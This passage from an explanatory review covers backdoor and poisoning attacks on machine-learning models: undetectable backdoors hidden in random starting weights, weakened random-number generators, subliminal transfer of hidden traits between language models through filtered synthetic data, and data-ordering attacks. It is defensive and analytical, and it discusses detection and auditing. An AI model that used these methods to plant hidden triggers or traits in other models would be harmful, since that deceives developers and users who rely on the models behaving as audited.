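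Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the test's access to the model. A black-box test can only send inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box test can read every weight. The random-feature backdoor is computationally undetectable even with white-box tests.

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a black-box construction that works for any classifier. The attacker adds a circuit that overrides the model's answer when part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding a triggering input without the key would require forging a signature, but someone who reads the network may notice the extra circuit. The method is closer to an architectural backdoor than to tampering with starting weights.

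Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training by gradient descent because the circuit, like an architectural trigger detector, stays off for ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never alters it. The rewritten network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the vote stays the same and every gradient is zero. The practical threat from this second result is limited because the proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, whose gradient is already zero almost everywhere, and because a customer would probably notice if fine-tuning had no effect.

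"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor in the starting weights could survive gradient descent. Random-feature models avoid the problem because they never train the first layer. Most networks do train it, and each update could disturb the half-integer pattern the backdoor depends on.

### A deep network with a frozen first layer

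Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also keep the first layer frozen, but they allow many trained layers after it. Their network computes

$$M(x) = h(Ax),$$

where *A* is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that turns *n* input values into a much smaller number, *m*. Developers sometimes use such a matrix to shrink data because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The function *h* stands for all the later layers, which the developer can train in any way that respects a second constraint.

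That constraint limits how unevenly *h* may stretch distances. If it multiplies some distances by 10 and others by 2, its distortion is 5, and the proof works only if this ratio stays bounded. No later layer may discard information, which rules out an ordinary classifier that ends in ten class scores, but a network that produces an embedding, a list of numbers used to compare inputs, can qualify. The third constraint is that inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

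The attacker picks a random key *z* with *n* entries, each +1 or −1. They then draw each row of *A* from the normal distribution, on the condition that multiplying it by *z* gives almost zero. It follows that

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax.$$

The row (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the key (1, −1, 1, 1) have a dot product of 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0. Adding the key to the input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives (11, 19, 31, 41), and the row's dot product with either input is therefore 54. The later layers receive almost the same numbers for both inputs and must produce almost the same output.

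Unlike the 2022 backdoor, which makes a model treat similar inputs as different, this one makes it treat distant inputs as alike. If the input has 10,000 values, *x* and *x* + *z* are 100 units apart, and the owner can move further by adding a larger multiple of *z*. A system that matches images by comparing their embeddings might treat two visibly different images as the same. But the owner can't make an arbitrary pair of images match, because the difference between them has to be a multiple of *z*.

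The key is hard to detect because honest matrices have such keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s, and some of them nearly cancel every row by chance. The difficulty is finding one. Planting a key makes a matrix more likely in proportion to the number of keys it has, *N*(*A*):

$$\text{backdoored density}(A) \propto \text{honest density}(A) \times N(A).$$

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that *N*(*A*) varies little from one matrix to the next, so the honest and backdoored distributions almost coincide.

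### How well hidden, and how strong?

Their theorem gives two bounds. The first limits the total variation distance between an honest model and a backdoored one. The second concerns the backdoor's strength, which compares the owner with outsiders. To find it, take the smallest gap between the outputs for two different inputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, and divide it by the largest gap the owner gets by using the key. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner an advantage. Without constants and logarithms, and with β for the distortion, the bounds are

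$$\text{distance} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}.$$

For 10,000 input values and *m* = 500, the ratio *n*/*m* is 20. Since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million and √(*nm*) is about 2,236, the strength is about 469/β. The table compares this with *m* = 100.

| *m* | *n*/*m* | Distance | Strength before dividing by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 0.22 | about 470 |
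| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | about 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

If half the models an auditor receives are backdoored, no test can identify more than 61% of models correctly at a distance of 0.22, or more than 55% at 0.10. Guessing would get 50%. More compression helps the attacker on both counts, but it discards more of the information the model needs.

An auditor can still gain a small advantage, with little computation, by summing the squares of all the entries in *A*. For *m* = 100, the sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, because the condition on each row lowers that row's total by about 1. The sum has a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a shift of 100 is very weak evidence about a single model. The auditor would need about 1,800 models with separately planted keys for the combined shift to reach three standard deviations.

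The distortion can quickly cancel out the guaranteed strength. The theorem covers networks with leaky ReLU, which by default multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Each such layer can multiply the distortion by 100. With *m* = 500, the guaranteed strength drops to 4.7 after one layer and below 1 after two. With *m* = 100, it stays above 1 for 13 layers if the other operations add no distortion. Rounding would also limit the advantage on real hardware, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits.

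These are guarantees, so the real advantage could be larger. Bogdanov and colleagues tested single layers with 100 inputs and planted keys that cancelled the rows much more exactly than the theorem allows. The key produced outputs within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, while the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.03. In a standard check, the rows of one such matrix still looked normally distributed, but the statistical proof doesn't apply to cancellation this exact. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail to detect the key, but leave the question open.

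They also trained a small embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, with a first layer that turned 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time. Adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot moved its embedding much less than swapping in a different boot did. This shows that the method runs on a working network, but the theorem guarantees little at this size. The rough formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength below 1 even without distortion.

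The 2022 random-Fourier backdoor has a strength of less than 1 by the same measure, an observation that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This means that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples, inputs altered to produce a wrong answer, than the key provides. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the key gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. This removes much of the practical threat, because Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key would work with much smaller changes than ordinary adversarial examples need.

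### Why the backdoor persists

The 2026 backdoor persists because training never changes *A*. A user can fine-tune the later layers on clean data, or even replace them and train new ones from scratch, and the first layer will still give nearly the same result for *x* and *x* + *z*. The Swedish user in the BadNets experiment also kept the layers that contained the trigger detector, but here the design requires the user to keep them.

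The theorem doesn't cover a user who unfreezes the first layer. Each training step would then change *A* by an amount that depends on the training inputs. These changes have no reason to cancel when multiplied by *z*, so the near-perfect cancellation would probably break down soon. An attacker therefore needs a victim who keeps the random first layer frozen, but today's large language models normally train their first layer.

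Other constructions target models closer to those in everyday use. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two from May 2026 for modern image classifiers, one by Choudhary and colleagues and one by Eggen and colleagues. These constructions have weaker guarantees, which either cover only efficient tests or rest on experiments.

### Which lattice assumption the proofs need

A lattice is the grid of points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of a fixed set of vectors. Finding the shortest step between two points of the grid is easy in two dimensions, but cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do this, even approximately, for every lattice in hundreds of dimensions.

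Goldwasser and colleagues need such an assumption to prove that their random-Fourier backdoor is undetectable. They assume that no efficient quantum algorithm can both estimate the length of the shortest vector and find a full set of short vectors in arbitrary lattices. An efficient test for the backdoor would yield such an algorithm.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability by counting keys, without any unproved assumption. They need an assumption only to prove strength, which means that outsiders can't find a key of their own. They assume that, given a random *A*, no efficient algorithm can find a list of bounded whole numbers, not all zero, that *A* maps very close to zero. This follows from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems on general lattices.

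On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than what counts as efficient. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry that makes cryptography faster. Neither backdoor proof relies on that symmetry, so the algorithm doesn't refute the assumptions of either proof. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm doesn't break the US post-quantum standards, but it expects the attack to improve.

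If someone found an efficient algorithm for all lattices, the 2022 backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability. The 2026 backdoor would stay hidden, because honest matrices have keys too, and finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it. But its owner could lose the advantage over outsiders.

### Weak standards for random numbers

Both attacks require control over the random numbers, and there is a precedent for that. The US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator called Dual EC, which became a default in a widely used cryptography library. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened the generator.

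Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the default random number generator in NumPy, a popular numerical library, to see how much harm this could do in machine learning. They attacked a safety check called randomised smoothing rather than the starting weights. The check adds random noise to many copies of an input and counts how often the model gives the same answer. It uses this count to calculate a certified radius, the distance within which changes to the input should not change the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a similar use of noise to neutralise backdoors that work through small changes to the input. That defence wouldn't help against the 2026 backdoor, because *x* and *x* + *z* still match if both receive the same noise.

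NumPy builds each normally distributed number from 64 random bits, one of which sets the sign. One version of the attack made some negative numbers positive, and another moved some numbers closer to zero. At the strongest setting, the certified radius for one image was 81 times too large. At the two settings that were hardest to detect, the radius was at most 18 and 6 times too large, and it was inflated by at least half for 9% and 7% of the images compared.

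The randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, miss the attack only when sequences are short, although Dahiya and colleagues report that the tests fail to detect it. Both of the subtle settings passed three of the tests at 100 bits, NIST's minimum length for those tests, but all three tests detected them at a million bits. At that length, only about 300 of 1,000 sequences from each setting passed the simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros. At least 980 should pass with a good generator.

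Their broader criticism is more convincing. NIST designed the tests for cryptography, where the numbers have to be unpredictable. Machine learning also needs them to follow the right distribution, and the code that turns raw bits into normal numbers gives an attacker another place to interfere. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want standards that test the finished numbers, with samples of around 100,000. With only 5,000 numbers, a common test of normality missed one of the subtle settings. The NIST suite takes hours to run, so developers can't realistically use it to monitor a generator during training.

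Better tests would catch a crudely altered generator but would do little to detect a planted matrix, because the theorem limits what any test of the finished numbers can reveal. A defender would have to check how the numbers were produced, for instance by regenerating them from a published seed.

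## Can a model pick up hidden traits from another model's output, and must the two share starting weights?

A model can pick up a hidden trait from another model's output even if the two had different starting weights. Shared starting weights strengthened the effect in one family of small language models but made no detectable difference in another. An attacker might therefore pass a planted behaviour from one model to another through harmless-looking data, without tampering with the random seed of either.

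Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, usually to get similar abilities from a cheaper model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait unrelated to anything in the teacher's output. This effect is now called subliminal learning.

### A preference carried by numbers

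Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment on open models. They told the teacher that it loves cats, then had it continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer containing anything except numbers and separators. The student began as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, and trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Nief and colleagues then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings and counted how often it mentioned cats.

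Cloud and colleagues found the effect with Python code as well as numbers. Cloud and colleagues also had other language models search the data for the trait, but the models didn't find it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). The effect was consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent in open models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which the trait passed from teacher to student was a backdoor rather than a favourite animal.

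Used as an attack, this exploits inductive bias only in the loose sense, because the attacker has to supply the training data. But each number sequence can be a valid answer to its prompt, and the student's own weights determine what else it learns from the sequences.

### Why matching outputs can copy a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start as copies of the same model. Suppose training then changes the teacher slightly, and the change affects the outputs the student learns from. A small training step towards matching those outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

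Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its output on number prompts is *a* + 2*b*, and its tendency to name cats is *a*. A teacher and a student both start as copies of this model with *a* = *b* = 1, so each has a number output of 3. Training the teacher to favour cats raises its *a* to 2 and its number output to 4. The student then trains to match that output. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −1 for *a* and −2 for *b*, so a step of size 0.1 moves the student to *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1.2. Its tendency to name cats has risen, although none of its training examples mentioned cats. If training continues until the number outputs match, the student's *a* ends at 1.2, a fifth of the way to the teacher's value.

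Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the general argument. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* record how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by roughly *J*Δ, and the student's first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^\top (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

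This is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs. The argument needs a common starting point so that *J* is the same for both models, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out. A toy student starting at *a* = 0 and *b* = 3 would output 6, so to get down to 4 it would lower *a*, moving away from the teacher. A student starting at *a* = *b* = 0 would raise *a*. With different starting weights, the theorem neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out.

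The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the overlap lasts. Their small network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the students nevertheless classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

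About 78% of the student's steps had a very small component in the direction of better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the component causes the transfer in this network. Removing it is less useful as a defence, because whoever does so has to know the trait already.

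Transfer also depends on how much of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while training it normally on digits. The student copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A very narrow student network picked up about 41% of the teacher's clothing error rate, but two small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none. In a separate test with spare outputs, transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting weights.

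### Separating the things two models can share

In the theorem, "starting weights" means the weights from which teacher and student begin fine-tuning, so both must be copies of one pretrained model. The term can also mean the random weights a model has before pretraining. Two models that shared those but saw their pretraining data in different orders don't meet the theorem's condition.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied these factors separately, mostly in 160-million-parameter Pythia models and one-billion-parameter OLMo models. They trained each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on filtered number sequences that the teacher generated. They measured how likely each student was to name that animal when given sentence openings not used in training. Control students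 trained on numbers from a model without the added preference.

The table shows the share of runs in which the student's probability was higher than that of every control for that pair of models. The median gain, in percentage points, covers only those runs.

| Family | What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
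| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not text corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Text corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Even in the weakest Pythia result, where neither factor was shared, 5,010 of 26,879 runs beat every control, far more than chance would produce. When Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the control label 20,000 times, the count was at most 586 in 95% of the reshuffles and never reached 5,010. But most runs in this group showed no clear transfer, and in half of those that did, the gain was under one point.

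In Pythia, shared starting weights clearly helped, but sharing only the data order did not. The pooled medians of 1.9 and 0.8 aren't directly comparable because they cover different animals. For dogs alone, the median gain was larger with neither factor shared (5.6 points) than with only the data order shared (3.3).

In OLMo, the differences among the three mismatched rows could easily be chance. The tests of the two families weren't quite the same, though, because Pythia models that shared starting weights also learned from the same text in a different order, while OLMo models that shared starting weights learned from different text. Shared starting weights may help only when the text is shared too.

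Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures. It was stronger than in every control in 18% of runs between Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, and in 14% between Pythia and OLMo. These results contradict Hadley and Gultepe's view that the two models must share starting weights. Their main evidence was that adding the same random noise to both models' weights made transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This suggests that accidental links between numbers and animals matter, but Hadley and Gultepe didn't test separately trained models.

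Some of the signal in Pythia is also much simpler than a pattern that only a model with the same starting weights could pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw that preserved only how often each number tended to appear. The new sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

The largest Pythia effects between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. OLMo students got only slightly worse at this. All the traits were simple preferences, mostly for animals, so the percentages may not hold for a harmful behaviour in a large assistant.

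### A mislabelled set of seeds

Tang and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order. They planned to use three published PolyPythias models that were supposed to differ from the standard Pythia only in their starting weights. The first saved files did contain different random weights, but one training step later all three models had exactly the same weights as the standard model, so something had reset them.

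Tang and colleagues confirmed this using rows of the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. A few rows are padding that no text uses, so training only shrinks them all by the same factor. In the finished models, those rows still pointed in the same direction as the standard model's starting values. An auditor can run the same check on other models if the developer has kept the early files. Tang and colleagues had to train new models for their comparison.

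They also retrained the standard model on different hardware, using the same starting weights, data order and version of the training code. Transfer between the original and the copy was only about as strong as between models with different data orders, so rerunning the seed had again failed to reproduce the model.

### Is it an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains a small correction:

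$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* is their rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of this method. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer from full fine-tuning in three models. In its experiments, transfer also required an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and did not occur with plain gradient descent.

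Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, using plain gradient descent at a well-chosen learning rate. AdamW, a variant of Adam, produced none at any of eight learning rates, even when it disturbed the model at least as much as gradient descent did. Tang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which full fine-tuning failed with 10,000 examples but worked with far more. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports another successful case, in which the teacher was biased by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

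Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is therefore too strong if that means it can't occur without LoRA. But the students that acquired the trait in Tang and colleagues' tests also became worse at predicting ordinary text. The probability they assigned to the correct next token fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 55, on a geometric average. A developer would probably notice that and discard the model.

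Nief and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that the effect is fragile. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-favouring teacher, using a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The training prompt worked much like a backdoor's trigger, so an audit that used only the default prompt would have missed the preference.

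### Checking for a transferred trait

Developers face the most risk when they fine-tune a model on the output of another model descended from the same release. An auditor should therefore record which model produced each synthetic dataset and what that model was built from. Different ancestry lowers the risk in some cases but doesn't guarantee that the data is free of hidden traits.

Filtering by content isn't enough either. Traits still transferred in the number experiments, where the training data contained no words, and *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring positive sentiment about New York City or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text.

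Some distillation also gives the student the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which a text filter does not check. Tang and colleagues tested this by screening animal references out of text the students wrote themselves, then training the students on the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairs from different families. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, deleting 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation sharply reduced transfer. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, so much of the signal in that pairing was the teacher's raised probability for animal names.

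Testing the student only for the suspected trait can miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 possible answers in each category, such as colours or cities, using teachers and students built from the same model. In 75% of cases, the log-probability of some other answer rose more than that of the answer the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could make the student's log-probability for "green" rise more than for "emerald". An auditor would do better to test families of related answers under several system prompts.

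*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* identifies fine-tuning services as a possible route for poisoning, but notes that nobody can reliably predict which traits will transfer. The trait may also fade as training continues. When Tang and colleagues kept training OLMo students on the same teacher's numbers, the average same-model effect fell to about half its peak. One Pythia model kept only 11%.

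## Can the order of clean training data plant a backdoor?

An attacker who chooses which genuine examples a model sees at each training step can plant a backdoor in a small image classifier, even though every example has the right label. But the attack that achieved this also showed the model some examples more often than others, so it changed more than their order. There is little evidence that the resulting backdoor survives later clean training.

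Shumailov and colleagues (2021) introduced the attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. They interfered only with the data loader, the code that passes training examples to the model, and left the dataset, labels and architecture unchanged.

### Why order matters

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights after each batch, so the gradient for the second batch depends on where the first one left them. For *N* batches, Shumailov and colleagues write the final weights as

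$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + \dots$$

Here *θ*₁ is the starting weights, *η* is the step size, and *g*ⱼ is the gradient of batch *j*'s loss at the starting weights. *H*ⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes how quickly that gradient changes as the weights move. The dots stand for smaller terms. The double sum depends on the order of the batches because each *H*ⱼ multiplies only the gradients of earlier batches, while the first sum is the same in any order.

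Take a model with one weight, which starts at 0, a step size of 0.1, and two batches with the losses

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_B = 2(\theta + 1)^2.$$

Batch A pulls the weight *θ* towards 1, with gradient *θ* − 1, and batch B pulls it more strongly towards −1, with gradient 4(*θ* + 1). If A comes first, the weight moves from 0 to 0.1, where B's gradient is 4.4, and the second step takes it to −0.34. If B comes first, the weight moves from 0 to −0.4, where A's gradient is −1.4, and the second step takes it to −0.26.

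The formula gives the same answers. At the starting weight, the gradients are −1 for A and 4 for B, and the second derivatives are 1 and 4. The first sum moves the weight to −0.3 in either order. The order-dependent term then adds 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 if A comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04 if B does, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.08. In general, swapping two batches changes the result by about

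$$\eta^2 (H_A\, g_B - H_B\, g_A).$$

The effect of order is tiny when the step size is small. With a step of 0.01, both orders move the weight by about 0.03, and the results differ by only 0.0008. An attacker therefore has to make many small effects add up. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that these effects mostly cancel when the order is random, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, but that it can grow in proportion to the number of steps when the order is consistent. Over 10,000 steps, a random order would produce about 100 times the effect of one step, while a consistent order could produce up to 10,000 times.

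The toy model also shows why a difference may not last. If the two versions, at −0.34 and −0.26, both continue training on A followed by B, each pair of steps multiplies the gap between them by 0.54, so ten pairs shrink it from 0.08 to less than 0.0002. The gap closes because the toy problem has only one point where training can settle. A neural network has many possible solutions, so a different order early in training can lead to a different solution, and later training won't necessarily bring the two versions together.

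### Reordering, reshuffling and replacement

Shumailov and colleagues tested three ways of interfering with the loader. Suppose a dataset has six images, a to f, and an unmodified loader delivers them in batches of two.

| Loader | Batches in one epoch | Does every image appear once? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | ab, cd, ef | Yes |
| Reordering whole batches | ef, ab, cd | Yes |
| Reshuffling images between batches | ad, cf, be | Yes |
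| Replacing images | ab, ab, ce | No |

An epoch is normally one full pass through the dataset. In the table, sampling with replacement means the model sees a and b twice and never sees d or f. The images are all genuine, but the attacker has changed how often they appear as well as their order.

Reordering batches had almost no effect under realistic conditions, where the loader formed new batches for each epoch, as ordinary shuffling does. This is probably because large random batches from the same dataset have similar gradients and second derivatives, so the two products in the swap formula nearly cancel.

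Reshuffling gives the attacker more control. They can rank individual images by the model's current loss on them, then fill some batches with easy images and others with hard ones. On CIFAR-10 this made accuracy collapse, and in some cases a single epoch arranged this way undid earlier progress. The attack can waste much of someone's computing budget, but a customer is unlikely to deploy a classifier that failed to learn.

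### Imitating a poisoned batch

Shumailov and colleagues used replacement to plant the backdoor. The attacker starts with a batch they would like to train on, made of images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. They calculate the gradient this batch would produce but never show it to the victim's model. Instead, they search the genuine data for a batch *B* with nearly the same gradient:

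$$\min_{B\,\subset\,\text{genuine data}} \big\lVert \nabla L(B) - \nabla L(\text{poisoned batch}) \big\rVert.$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the poisoned batch has the gradient (2, 1). One genuine image has the gradient (3, −1) and another has (1, 3). Neither is very close to the poisoned gradient, but their average is exactly (2, 1). A training step on those two images therefore changes the weights just as the poisoned batch would have. A real network has far more weights, so a batch of genuine images will match the poisoned gradient only roughly.

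Replacement changes which gradients go into the first sum, so this attack has a much larger effect than one that relies on the small second-order term. It also makes "data ordering" a loose name for the method. The attack falls on the border between the strict and loose senses of attacking inductive bias, because every image and label is clean but the attacker controls how often the model sees each one.

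On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 91% ± 13 of triggered images when the attacker had access to the victim's model. Without that access, the attacker has to calculate gradients on a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the victim's. The success rate with a surrogate was 68% ± 19. Ordinary poisoning with triggered images reached 99%.

These are impressive results for an attack that never shows the model its trigger. But they come from the best of three batch sizes and one of the two triggers that Shumailov and colleagues tried, and the victim normally chooses the batch size. The wide spread also suggests that some runs produced a much weaker backdoor. An attacker who controls the data loader for a single expensive training run can't count on getting a strong one.

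An older attack, *Witches' Brew* (2020), also matches gradients, but does so by slightly altering correctly labelled images until their average gradient points in the direction that would make the model misclassify one chosen image. Gradient sizes change too much during training for an exact match at every stage, so the method matches only the direction, using one fixed model. Once the altered images are in the dataset, the attacker needs no further access. Replacement leaves no altered images for an auditor to find, but the attacker must stay in the data loader and keep choosing batches as the weights change.

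Attacking a large language model this way would take a lot of computing power. Calculating the gradient of one candidate batch takes about as much as the main calculation in a training step, so an attacker who tried 100 candidates at every step would need roughly 100 times the computing power of the training run itself. Using a much smaller surrogate model would reduce this, but the surrogate attack was clearly weaker even on small image classifiers.

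There is even less evidence on whether such a backdoor would persist. Shumailov and colleagues tracked the effects of one attack for 90 epochs, but that attack reduced accuracy rather than planting a backdoor. Their backdoor is stored in ordinary weights, like the BadNets one, so clean fine-tuning would probably weaken it, and retraining from scratch with an uncompromised data loader should remove it. Later training can weaken even backdoors planted with poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), backdoors seemed robust to the order of the poisoned data and to continued pretraining. But fine-tuning a poisoned Pythia-6.9B language model on simulated alignment data, meant to prevent malicious behaviour, cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

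### What order can do by itself

LeDoux's own experiment gives the clearest evidence that order alone can decide what a network learns. The task was arithmetic modulo 9,973, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the training set covered 0.3% of the possible inputs. Every network saw the same examples the same number of times. The network trained with ordinary random shuffling reached only 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs. Networks trained with two fixed orders, each repeated every epoch, reached 99.5% after 487 and 659 epochs. One of these orders was random, and LeDoux just reused it. Another fixed order, designed to work against the task, prevented the network from learning it.

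The order also affected how the network solved the problem. The network learned to represent numbers as combinations of waves, and the pattern in the ordering determined their basic frequency. The same frequency appeared with every random seed LeDoux tested, though no single training example contained it.

This is inductive bias in the strict sense, because the data are identical and only their order favours one solution. It is still far from a backdoor. Modular arithmetic has a regular structure that an ordering can mirror, while photographs and web pages are much less regular. An attacker would also need an order that favours a specific wrong answer to a specific trigger, whereas these orders mainly determined whether the network learned the right rule.

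LeDoux attributes about 85% of the total size of the gradients in each epoch to the order of the examples, even with random shuffling. That figure includes all the random effects that later cancel, so it doesn't measure how far an attacker could steer the result. As LeDoux notes, inspecting the examples wouldn't reveal the manipulation, but a log of the order in which the model actually received them could.

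A follow-up attack that relied on order alone had much less effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to silence ReLU units, as Grosse and colleagues had done by rearranging the starting weights. They built a short sequence of genuine images of handwritten digits for the start of training. At each position, the attack tries every unused image in a pool of 5,000 and picks the one that leaves the lowest total weight in a chosen layer. A sequence of 100 images takes almost 500,000 trials.

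After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% with this sequence and 95.93% without it. Some of that gap could be chance, because Li, Qiu and colleagues ran each condition only once, and a 50-image sequence lowered accuracy less than a 20-image one. Neither this attack nor a second one planted a backdoor. The second attack added 200 synthetic images, all with the same digit label, and usually lowered accuracy to between 86% and 88%, even though the victim shuffled the data.

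### How much does an honest shuffle matter?

Ordinary language models give a rough idea of how much chance alone changes. *PolyPythias* found that models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 at the end of training. Kappa is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On a question with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Many of the disagreements probably came from questions the models could only guess at because they were so small, with at most 410 million parameters.

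Two of the ten largest models had unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in their training loss. Such anomalies can happen by accident, so they are weak evidence of tampering.

These comparisons can't isolate data order, because each new seed also changed the starting weights. The training software also shuffled documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changed which documents appeared side by side in a sequence as well as the order of the sequences.

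### Could an attacker do it with a seed?

A reader commenting on *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, objected that an attacker who can interfere with the data loader could presumably change the data as well. Another commenter replied that someone could submit a small code change that fixes the random seed, supposedly to make training more reproducible, and reviewers would probably accept it. The same commenter suggested attacking the random number generator from a shared cloud machine, or reordering the links on web pages that a data-collecting program visits.

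These routes need less access than controlling the data loader, but they give the attacker much less control. A 32-bit seed selects one of about 4.3 billion shuffles, while the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 have about 10^213,000 possible orders. The attacker would have to train a model with each seed to find out what it does. An ordinary shuffle uses every image once per epoch, so no seed could produce the replacement attack.

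### A related attack on dropout

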